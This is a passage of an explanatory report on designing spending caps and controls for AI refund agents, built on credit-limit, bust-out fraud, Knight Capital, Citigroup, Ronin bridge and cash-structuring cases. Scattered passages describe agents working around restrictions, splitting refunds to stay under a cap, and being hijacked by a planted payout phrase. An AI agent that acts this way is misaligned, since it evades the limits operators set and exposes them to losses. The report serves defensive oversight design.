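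A newer method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) describes a test of this method at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, using 1,000 simulated customers modelled on German cardholders with weak credit. Each customer started with a limit between €100 and €500. Over 24 months, the program repeatedly chose whether to keep each limit or raise it by up to 40%, to a maximum of €10,000.

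Two versions of the program earned €349,000 and €312,000, while a conventional optimiser working with the same default probabilities earned €458,000. (The paper's conclusion gives the better program's total as over €380,000, which contradicts its results.) The version with the lower total was earning more per month by the end, but it had lost an average of €2,700 a month during the first 11 months, partly because it tried large limits on risky customers. An operator who let a program learn an agent's caps this way would lose money on the experiments.

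The simulation probably makes high limits look better than they are. With the paper's example settings, a customer with a 50% probability of default uses only 7.5% more credit than a completely safe customer with the same limit, so the simulated customers draw very little of their unused credit before they default. The simulation also doesn't include fraudsters, and the program can never lower a limit, although lowering limits quickly is one of the main advantages of an adaptive system.

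A bank may also raise limits to increase its profits, not just to reward safe behaviour. According to *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026), people who carry debt from month to month generate most credit card profits, and many of them have trouble with self-control. Researchers know little about which customers receive increases they didn't ask for, since most datasets don't record who initiated an increase. An operator should decide what an agent's record is meant to measure. If the cap rises with the number of refunds completed, for example, an agent that approves every request will get the highest cap.

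### Bust-out fraud

Adaptive limits treat good conduct as evidence of low risk, and some fraudsters exploit this. In bust-out fraud, someone opens accounts, pays on time until the limits rise, then uses all the available credit and disappears. The fraudster often uses a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented personal details. TransUnion's *Looking Ahead* describes fraudsters in Britain who begin with phone contracts or small loans and default once they have access to larger amounts. According to FICO's *Understanding Synthetic Identity Fraud and How to Prevent It*, fraudsters may spend months or years building a record.

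A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 customers are patient fraudsters who never miss a payment, while honest customers miss 2% of their monthly payments. After two years, all of the fraudsters but only 62% of the honest customers still have a perfect record, so the share of fraudsters among customers with perfect records has risen to about 3 in 10,000.

The credit agency TransUnion estimated in *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud* that bust-outs cost card issuers $1 billion a year. Chargebacks911's *eCommerce Fraud Knowledge Guide* also cites TransUnion as saying that 0.02% of customers commit bust-outs and that the average loss is $27,000 per bust-out. This implies an average loss of only $5.40 per customer. The $27,000 is about five times the average limit on the cards that Agarwal and colleagues studied, which suggests that a typical fraudster maxes out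 several cards.

Losses from synthetic identities also include fraud by people who never build a record. Mitek and Datos Insights project that US lenders will lose over $3.1 billion on unsecured credit to synthetic identities in 2026, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to CFO Dive.

Bust-outs also weaken the case for starting low. In the example with 1,000 new customers, low limits saved money because the 50 defaulters revealed themselves early. If 36 or more of them waited six months for the $5,000 limit before they spent anything, starting low would cost the bank more than it saved.

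Lenders can make waiting less attractive by raising limits slowly. A percentage cap on each increase gives less protection than it seems to, because the increases compound. At 40% a month, a €500 limit can reach €10,000 in nine months. With fixed steps of €250 every three months, the same rise would take nine and a half years.

Banks raise a customer's limit faster than they earn profit from the account, and they accept losses from some bust-outs to keep good customers. The safest rule would be to raise the limit only by the profit the account has already earned. A customer who started at $500 and brought in $300 would have a limit of $800, so a bust-out that took all $800 would leave the bank only $500 worse off overall. However, under this rule a good customer who brings in $10 a month would need 37 years to get from $500 to $5,000.

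A ceiling limits the damage however patient the fraudster is, but only if it covers all their accounts. According to Bank Systems & Technology, US regulators have said they expect lenders to add up a customer's related credit lines and check how the customer has performed before offering more credit. Synthetic identities get around this aggregation boundary because the bank doesn't know that ten customers are one person. Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* warns of rings that bust out across hundreds of accounts at once.

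Lenders also watch for sudden changes. The warning signs listed in Entersekt's *Bust-out fraud* include abrupt shifts in how a customer uses an account and several new accounts with similar identity details. If someone who usually spends $400 a month tries to spend $4,000 in a weekend, the bank can hold the payments until it has spoken to the customer. This check works even when the customer's record is perfect. A careful fraudster may raise their normal spending over several months to avoid it, so the bank should also set a fixed amount that always triggers a check.

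### Where an agent differs from a borrower

An operator can suffer a bust-out even if its AI agent never planned one. An attacker who finds a phrase that makes the refund agent pay out may wait to use it until the agent's cap has risen. A customer can also make several small, honest claims and then a large false one. In both cases, the agent's record looks excellent until the loss.

Banks can estimate a customer's risk because they have data on many similar customers. The database that Agarwal and colleagues used covers more than 400 million accounts in an average month. The operator of a refund agent may have only a few months of history from a single agent, and no similar agents to compare it with. Borrowers also have a reason to repay, since a default makes it harder to get credit in future, but a similar threat would not prevent a software fault in an agent.

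A borrower's habits usually change slowly, but an operator can replace an agent's model overnight. The payment tests by Chen and colleagues showed that two models from the same family can behave very differently. An agent should therefore return to the starting cap when it gets a new model, new tools or substantially different instructions. If the operator changes models every few months, the agent could spend much of its time at that cap. To shorten this period, the operator can run the new model on a copy of last month's requests, without making real payments, and compare its decisions with the ones that staff have checked. A bank can't rerun a customer's past year like this. The test covers only situations that have already come up, so it justifies a partial increase at most.

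Copies of the same agent can also fail together, which raises the capital needed. For the customer with a $5,000 limit, the Basel Committee's R of 0.04 gave $199 of capital. With an R of 0.24, the highest value it uses for companies, a third of borrowers would default in the stressed year and the capital would be about $890. If all the borrowers defaulted together, the capital would be about $2,800. A hundred copies of an agent that can all follow the same planted instruction are closer to this last case, so the operator should treat them as one borrower and give them a shared cumulative cap.

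Lowering an agent's cap by mistake wastes some staff time, while raising it by mistake can cost the whole new amount. So it makes sense to lower the cap automatically after an error but require a person's approval for each increase. The operator should also set a ceiling based on the largest single loss the business could absorb, and should not raise that ceiling because of a clean record, however long.

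## Caps on automated systems that failed or held: Knight Capital, Citigroup and the Ronin bridge

A limit based on the largest loss a business could absorb is useless unless software blocks actions that would exceed it. In August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its unmatched trades, but no software enforced it. Within 45 minutes, a faulty program built up unwanted positions worth more than 3,000 times that amount.

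### How Knight Capital passed its own limit

The fullest account of the Knight Capital failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

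In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

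The counter was in effect a cumulative cap on each customer's order, but it was part of the program it limited, so a change to the program could remove it without anyone noticing. A per-action cap would not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight also had several other limits and checks.

| Limit or check | Why it did not stop the router |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders as they arrived | The fault arose later, inside the router |
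| Price within 9.5% of the market | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account for unmatched trades | It had no link to the software that sent orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, and gave no alerts |
| 97 automatic emails about Power Peg, sent before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

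Senior staff saw the positions growing on the screen, but the screen did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of their total value, and at that rate the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. Even if an automatic stop had taken ten seconds to work, the positions would have reached only about $27 million and the loss about $2 million, by the same reasoning as the bound b + rD. But a false alarm would have interrupted many customers, because the router carried about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. Knight accepted that risk elsewhere, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically at a set loss.

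Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the law. The staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator reviewing an agent's limits should therefore start with a list of possible failures and look for the limit that would stop each one.

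Knight also had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

### What the US market access rule requires

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers' systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders with an erroneous price or size, judged individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers choose the thresholds themselves, but the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case,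 the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

A broker that checks an order before sending it also has to count the orders already waiting at the exchange. Suppose a broker has a threshold of $10 million, positions of $8 million and waiting orders of $3 million. If it counts only its positions, a new order for $1 million seems acceptable because the total would be $9 million. If all the waiting orders go through as well, the total will be $12 million. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out waiting orders. An agent's operator avoids this mistake by setting money aside before a payment starts, as in the *TrustBound* design.

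An operator could adopt most of the rule unchanged. Its customer threshold corresponds to a cap on refunds per customer, and its firm-wide threshold corresponds to a cap on all agents combined. Its duplicate check would suit the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, which often paid the same charge twice.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order form's field for the number of units instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended value.

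Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which produced warnings the trader could dismiss, and hard blocks, which cancelled the order whatever the trader did. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, a single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard blocks. The window showed 18 at a time, and without scrolling down, the trader pressed a button that dismissed every soft warning. The soft block for baskets above $100 million went off, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, without the price feed, showed only that the basket's value could not be found.

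A shorter list might not have been enough, because the trader also clicked OK on the next window, which showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

Citigroup could have known that its warnings were weak. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up with a relevant warning about price limits, and later explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently. Internal auditors also reported that year that managers did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks.

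The table shows what happened to the 349 orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The values add up to $1.4 billion less than $444 billion. That is also the amount sold, so the last row may exclude completed sales.)

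Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the whole day. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute, which gave the trader time to notice a strange position at 09:07 and cancel the orders at 09:10, 14 minutes after placing them. The loss was $48 million. If the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once, the trader would probably have noticed too late. Slow execution can protect an operator when other limits fail. A refund agent could use the same protection, since customers would hardly notice if large refunds went out an hour later.

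The monitoring teams were slower than the trader. One team escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and its warning email went out 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

A soft block is even weaker if the warning goes only to an AI agent. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and an agent doesn't need a workaround for a warning it can dismiss. The warning should go to a person, preferably not the one who gave the agent the task, since that person may share the mistake. The Citigroup trader, for example, approved the basket several times, each time believing it was worth $58 million.

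### Hard blocks set too high

The trader could not dismiss Citigroup's hard blocks, but they were too loose. He or she meant to create a basket of orders averaging about $166,000. The next table compares each limit with the intended order or basket.

| Limit | Amount | Multiple of the intended size |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block on one order | $50 million | 300 |
| Hard block on one order | $2 billion | 12,000 |
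| Hard block on one order, after the incident | $250 million | 1,500 |
| Soft block on the whole basket | $100 million | 1.7 |
| Hard block on the whole basket, after the incident | $4 billion | 69 |

The mistake made each order about 7,700 times larger, which raised the average order to about $1.3 billion. That was still under the $2 billion hard block, and 291 of the 349 orders got through. A cap set at 12,000 times normal use stops a typical order only if a mistake enlarges it by more than that.

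Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, though its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concludes that such a block would have stopped the whole basket. A limit on each order cannot replace it, because even at the new level of $250 million per order, 349 orders could total $87 billion.

The new $4 billion limit on baskets would not block smaller errors. If a trader types one zero too many, a $58 million basket becomes a $580 million one, and only a soft block applies. In the 2022 error, Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value it sold, and the same rate on $580 million would be nearly $20 million. But Citigroup can't simply lower the limit to $100 million, because the desk also does much larger trades. The client order behind the trader's basket exposed the desk to about $1.1 billion.

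A cap can be tighter if it depends on the transaction. The trader was hedging, which means selling shares to offset the risk of a client's order, and a hedge should not be larger than the position it offsets. Software that capped the hedge at the size of that position would have set a limit of about $1.1 billion that morning, and a much lower one for a small client. The SEC similarly criticises Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered. For a refund agent, the natural limit is the amount the customer paid. This would block a $100 refund on a $10 order, which a fixed $100 cap would allow.

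### How limits weaken over time

A well-chosen limit can become too loose. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share if its price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the incident, the system suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later. Operators can avoid this problem by setting an end date when they raise a limit for a busy season.

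In another Citigroup system, traders also changed a maximum-value limit themselves about 985 times in 14 months without the approval company policy required, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the traders did not know they needed approval. Still, a limit that its users can change is closer to a soft block than a hard one.

A software change can disable a limit. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its technicians to remove a check that another system already performed. Because of a bug, removing it also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Four months later, the system sent more than a million orders for one share at about 600 a second. An exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did because the disabled control could not raise an alarm.

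Hard blocks can also cause losses. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent one part in time, so the bank bought 2 million shares and sold none. This pushed up the price and cost Citigroup $2.7 million. If an agent's actions depend on each other, the software should approve or refuse them together.

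### The Ronin bridge before and after its caps

Ronin is a blockchain, or shared digital ledger, used mainly for the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge lets players move assets to and from Ethereum, a much larger blockchain. The bridge releases a withdrawal when enough validators, the computers that confirm transactions, sign it. In March 2022, any five of the nine validators could approve a withdrawal of any size.

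Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, attackers compromised an employee and gained control of these four. They obtained the fifth signature through a permission that Sky Mavis had stopped using in December 2021 but had not revoked. On 23 March, they took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) in two transactions, worth about $615 million in total. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

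The bridge reopened in June 2022 with new limits. Ronin announced that larger withdrawals would need more signatures, and that those of $10 million or more would also need human review, which could take seven days. It later published limits for each currency. The table combines Ronin's *Withdrawal limits* with the approval rules in an earlier version of its documentation.

| Withdrawal | Ether | USDC | Approval |
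|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Below 1,000 | Below 1 million | 70% of validators |
| Tier 2 | 1,000 or more | 1 million or more | 90% of validators |
| Tier 3 | 4,000 or more | 2 million or more | 90% of validators and a human reviewer |
| Daily total for tiers 1 and 2 | 4,500 | 2.5 million | |

The tiers let small withdrawals through quickly and reserve the slow checks for amounts that could do serious damage. The daily total prevents a thief from splitting a theft into many withdrawals of 3,999 ether to avoid review. Tier 3 withdrawals do not count toward the daily total, so if a reviewer approves a fraudulent one, the loss can be any size.

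On 6 August 2024, a faulty upgrade made the Ronin bridge misread how many signatures a withdrawal needed. According to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024), someone withdrew about 3,996 ether, worth $9.8 million, at 09:37 and nearly 2 million USDC at 10:11. (MEV bots are programs that look for profitable blockchain transactions.) Ronin paused the bridge four minutes after the second withdrawal. The withdrawals came to about 1.4% of the more than $850 million the bridge held. The money had gone to white hats, hackers who expose flaws without keeping the money. They returned everything and received a $500,000 reward.

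### What the two thefts can and cannot show

Ronin said the limit "effectively prevented further damage". Both withdrawals stopped just short of the amount that triggers human review, which partly supports this claim. The upgrade had broken the signature check, but the size limit still worked because it did not depend on the number of signatures.

The comparison with 2022 is suggestive but not a controlled test. The 2022 attackers were thieves, whom the FBI linked to a North Korean group, while the white hats in 2024 reported the flaw themselves and might have stopped anyway. Ronin took six days to notice the 2022 theft and about 40 minutes to respond to the 2024 withdrawals, and it had changed its validators and security procedures in between. The white hats could also have taken about 500 more ether and 500,000 more USDC before reaching the daily totals, so their withdrawals are weak evidence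 of how well those totals work.

The cap greatly reduces the possible loss even when detection is slow, as long as thieves cannot change it or get a reviewer's approval. At August 2024 prices, the two daily totals come to about $13.5 million. If thieves had taken that much every day and Ronin had again needed six days to notice, the loss could have reached roughly $95 million, because six days can span seven calendar dates. This is far less than $615 million but eight times the amount actually taken. At 4,500 ether a day, the 2022 thieves would have needed 39 days to take 173,600 ether.

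The seven-day review for large withdrawals is useful only if someone examines the withdrawals while they wait. The review is slightly longer than the six days Ronin took to discover the 2022 theft, but Ronin discovered it only because the money was missing when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether. If the thief's withdrawal had still been waiting for approval, that user might have had no reason to complain. The review also delays honest customers, and the user's own withdrawal would have needed review under the new limits.

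Who can change a limit matters as much as its size. L2BEAT, a site that assesses blockchain projects, says that "governors" can change Ronin's thresholds and that each validator has a corresponding governor account. Thieves who took over enough of these governor accounts could raise the caps before stealing anything. Ronin compares governors to a "cold wallet", which stays offline, and validators to a "hot wallet", which is always connected. Keeping the two apart makes such a takeover harder. In its audit, the security firm Verichains similarly advised Ronin not to let validators unlock large withdrawals. When the bridge reopened, administrators could also reset the daily limit, which helps on a busy day but gives a thief another account to target.

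### Where to put an agent's cap

The safest place for a refund agent's cap is a separate program that holds the only key to the payment account. The agent sends each request to this program, which pays, rejects or escalates it. A budget check inside the agent's software can stop many loops, but a single bug could disable both the agent's judgement and its limit, much as the change in 2005 disabled Knight's counter. The agent should have no password that can raise the cap and no way to edit the program.

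The program should look up each refund's value itself. If the agent reports a refund as $58 when it is 58 units of something worth $7,700, a cap on the reported figure won't catch the error. If the program can't find the value, it should refuse the refund or escalate it. Citigroup's trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. But when the soft block on the whole basket couldn't calculate the total, it gave only a warning that the trader could dismiss.

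Before paying a refund, the program should add it to everything the agents have already paid or requested that day. The shop should base the cap on its own records. Suppose refunds normally come to $300 a day and reached $450 on the busiest day last year. A daily cap of $500 would rarely interfere, while a cap of $50,000 would let a fault pay out more than 160 times the normal amount. If business grows and the cap starts to block honest refunds, the owner can raise it, which is a small inconvenience compared with finding out after a fault that the cap was a hundred times too high.

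The operator should also decide in advance what happens when an agent reaches the cap. The program could stop all refunds until a named employee has reviewed the latest ones, and that employee should find the cause before restarting refunds. Knight's staff made their problem worse by trying to repair their router while it was still trading.

Operators should retest the limits after every software update. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. A shop can test the whole process by having the agent send a refund slightly above each limit to a dummy payment account and confirming that the program blocks it. It should also send several small refunds that together exceed the daily total, because an update can break the running total while leaving the per-action cap working.

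## Splitting cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report

A daily limit works only if the software adds up the right payments. American banks have long faced a similar problem with cash. They must file a report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Investigators can search the report later. It doesn't block the transaction, and handling that much cash is legal, but some customers still split their deposits so that no total reaches the threshold. People and programs can also split payments to get around an agent's cap.

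### What the bank adds up

Since 1987, banks have had to treat related cash transactions as one. *Aggregation*, the current rule in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to add up all the cash transactions it knows are by or on behalf of the same person in one business day, across all its US branches. Cash deposited at night or over a weekend counts toward the next business day, so a shop that deposits $4,000 on Friday night, $4,000 on Saturday and $4,000 on Sunday is treated as having deposited $12,000 on Monday.

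| Split by | Example with cash | Result under the same-day rule | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6,000 twice in one day at one bank | The bank adds them and reports $12,000 | Two $90 refunds on one order |
| Time | $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday | No report, because each day has its own total | One refund before midnight and one after |
| Place | $6,000 at each of two banks | No report, because each bank sees only its own half | One refund to a card and one as store credit |
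| Person | Two friends deposit $6,000 each for a third | No report, unless the bank knows whose money it is | One customer with two accounts |

Splitting a cash deposit avoids the report only if the parts count toward separate totals. Cash in and cash out are also totaled separately, so $6,000 in and $6,000 out on the same day produce no report.

Wider boundaries also cause problems. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a large bank that described reports naming more than 750 parties. Some investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to follow. Banks also differ in when they record who makes a cash deposit. Some do so for every deposit and others start at $500, but three large banks don't collect this information below $10,000. Those banks would find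 it hard to notice one person paying into several customers' accounts.

### Why splitting is a crime in itself

No total can catch deposits split across every boundary, such as between banks or days, so in 1986 Congress made it illegal to split transactions for the purpose of evading the report. Section 5324 in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers transactions with "one or more" banks over any number of days. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

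The government must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. The money can come from a legal source. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove the person knew splitting was illegal, and Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the law.

An operator can't rely on an agent's purpose in this way, because an agent with a $100 cap and a $180 refund to pay may send two $90 refunds simply to complete the task. The software should add up all refunds on the same order, whatever the agent's reason for dividing them.

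### A threshold that tightened by standing still

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, and inflation has made it much stricter since. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Banks and other firms filed 20.9 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut that number by at least 90%. The threshold became too tight because nobody reviewed it, which is also why Citigroup's price threshold became too loose.

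The threshold is still $10,000, but pressure to raise it grew in 2026. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) advanced a bill, H.R. 1799, that would raise the reporting thresholds and link them to inflation. In June the committee's chairman criticised FinCEN for leaving the thresholds out of a proposed rule. In July lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director on the subject, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

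In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury might raise the thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Considering the length of the relationship could reduce reports on established shops. But a patient money launderer can also become a long-standing customer first, as bust-out fraudsters do.

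### How investigators spot splitting

Someone who splits deposits usually leaves a pattern. The best data come from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the US Treasury inspector general who audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA randomly sampled investigations from 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money for suspected structuring, and 235 of the sampled investigations had usable transaction documents.

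| What the documents contained | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 209 | 89% |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 203 | 86% |
| Several transactions on the same day | 151 | 64% |
| Interviews with bank staff about what the customer knew | 93 | 40% |
| Reports the bank had filed on same-day totals | 87 | 37% |
| Some transactions above $10,000 | 68 | 29% |

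The first row shows bunching, where amounts cluster just below a threshold. Despite the 89%, a customer who deposits $9,500 may well be honest. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 business customers split their deposits, and that 89 of them make deposits of $9,000 to $10,000. If 5% of the honest customers also make deposits in that range, a bank that flags everyone who does so will flag 584 customers, 495 of them innocent.

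A better test compares the number of deposits just below $10,000 with the number just above it. If a shop's takings vary naturally, some deposits should fall on each side. The same test works on a refund agent's log. If the log contains 60 requests for $90 to $100 and only five for $100 to $110, somebody may be adjusting the amounts to fit a $100 cap. The count must include requests that went to staff, or the cap will cause the drop above $100. The operator should also check the price list, because a shop that sells many goods at $99 will have this pattern anyway.

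Rolling totals over a week or a month catch deposits split over time, but the weekly threshold has to depend on the customer. A café that deposits $2,500 in cash every day reaches $12,500 in five days without splitting anything. To catch deposits split between people, a bank can add up deposits across accounts that share an address, a phone number or the person who brings in the cash. Families and business partners can share these details too, so a match is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove splitting.

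Banks must also report suspicious activity, including transactions that seem designed to avoid the cash report. These reports have a public minimum, typically $5,000 in total, but above it banks rely on judgement rather than a fixed amount. According to GAO, FinCEN received more than 500,000 reports of suspected structuring below the $10,000 threshold in 2023. A customer who hears about the cash report and then splits the deposit can therefore cause the bank to file a suspicious activity report, which is more damaging to the customer.

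### What false alarms cost

The IRS seized money based on these patterns, usually before anyone had spoken to the owner. TIGTA sampled 306 of 431 investigations, dropped five that didn't fit, and could determine the source of the money in 278 of the rest. In 252 of those 278 cases (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any other illegal activity. Of those 252 cases, 210 involved businesses. The IRS found tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

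An owner whose money was lawful may still have split the deposits, so the error rate depends on what the IRS was trying to find. TIGTA also read the records of interviews with 229 owners.

| What counts as a correct seizure | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knew about the report and admitted staying below $10,000 | 141 of 229 | 62% |
| The money had an illegal source or use, or the owner broke tax law | 47 of 278 | 17% |
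| The money had an illegal source or use, not counting tax violations | 26 of 278 | 9% |

The patterns were fairly good at finding people who stayed under the threshold on purpose, but poor at finding other crimes. The 62% could be too high or too low. Some owners may have falsely denied their intention, while others may have made careless admissions, since agents told only five of the 229 about their rights. The sample contains only seizures, so it can't show how many splitters the IRS missed.

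In 54 cases, the owners gave reasonable explanations, such as an insurance policy that limited the amount of cash. Others said that a friend or someone from the bank had told them to stay below $10,000, or that they didn't want the hassle of filling out forms. In 43 of the 54 cases, the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

The IRS stopped most seizures of lawful money in October 2014. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in 2015. The agency later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back.

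The IRS often seized money before interviewing the owner so nobody could move it. A shop that suspects splitting can get the same protection less drastically by pausing further refunds to that customer and asking for an explanation. It should also check how long its own approvals take. If a $180 refund waits three days for a signature, honest employees will start sending two refunds of $90.

### Would a lower threshold help?

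A lower threshold forces someone splitting cash to make more deposits. Moving $50,000 without a report takes at least five deposits at the current threshold and ten at a threshold of $5,000. Each extra trip gives a bank clerk another chance to notice. But a program can make 250 small payments as easily as five, so a lower per-action cap alone does little against a faulty or hijacked agent.

Lowering the threshold increases the number of reports faster than it increases the splitter's work. According to GAO, doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut reports by 65% in 2023. If the same ratio held below $10,000, halving the threshold would nearly triple the number of reports, from 20.9 million to about 60 million. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, while several banks put it between $10 and $81. Across these estimates, the extra 39 million reports would cost from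 about $130 million to about $3 billion a year.

Investigators would probably never open most of these reports. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's search system. Still, the IRS says that in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had associated cash reports. In GAO's survey, about 76% of law enforcement agencies said a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help.

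In March 2025, FinCEN tried a lower threshold near the Mexican border, ordering money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of $200 or more, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order for businesses* (2026). Six months later, FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", as *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reports.

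One business and its owner challenged the $200 rule, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld a temporary block on enforcement. The court found that the business was likely to suffer irreparable harm from compliance costs and the loss of customers wary of the reports, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026). FinCEN's latest order keeps the $1,000 threshold and runs until March 2027. It covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico but none in California, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

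FinCEN also withdrew a proposal for a wider threshold reduction in November 2026. Banks would have had to keep and pass on records of cross-border transfers of $250 or more, but the threshold will stay at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

Another option is to report every transaction, whatever its size. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed said the best way to reduce their burden would be to send FinCEN data on every cash transaction, without a separate report. An agent's operator can do the equivalent easily, because the software can log every refund. The operator can then total the refunds by customer, order or week, and needs thresholds only to decide which ones a person should check.

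### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret may not stop people from splitting payments, because a fixed threshold is easy to find. If a shop sets a secret refund cap between $50 and $150, anyone who can see whether a refund went through can halve the range with each attempt and will know the cap to within a dollar after seven. An agent that keeps resubmitting smaller amounts until one passes will find the approximate cap without trying to.

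A threshold stays secret longer if people can't see whether they have crossed it. When customers split a cash deposit within a single day, the bank often adds up the parts and files a report without their knowledge, so the attempt doesn't teach them where the threshold is. A shop could similarly pay a refund and quietly mark it for review, but the review would come after the money was paid. A secret threshold is therefore better for choosing which payments to review afterwards than for blocking them.

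Keeping the threshold secret would also remove evidence of deliberate avoidance. Amounts can't bunch below a threshold that nobody knows, and prosecutors couldn't prove that someone meant to avoid it. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that even raising the $10,000 threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. Honest customers would also be unable to predict which payments will be delayed.

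A random threshold, drawn afresh for each refund, leaves no fixed line to find. The way it is drawn matters. If it always falls between $50 and $150, four refunds of $45 will always pass. Splitting stops helping if the threshold follows an exponential distribution, which makes small values common and large ones rare. With an average threshold of M:

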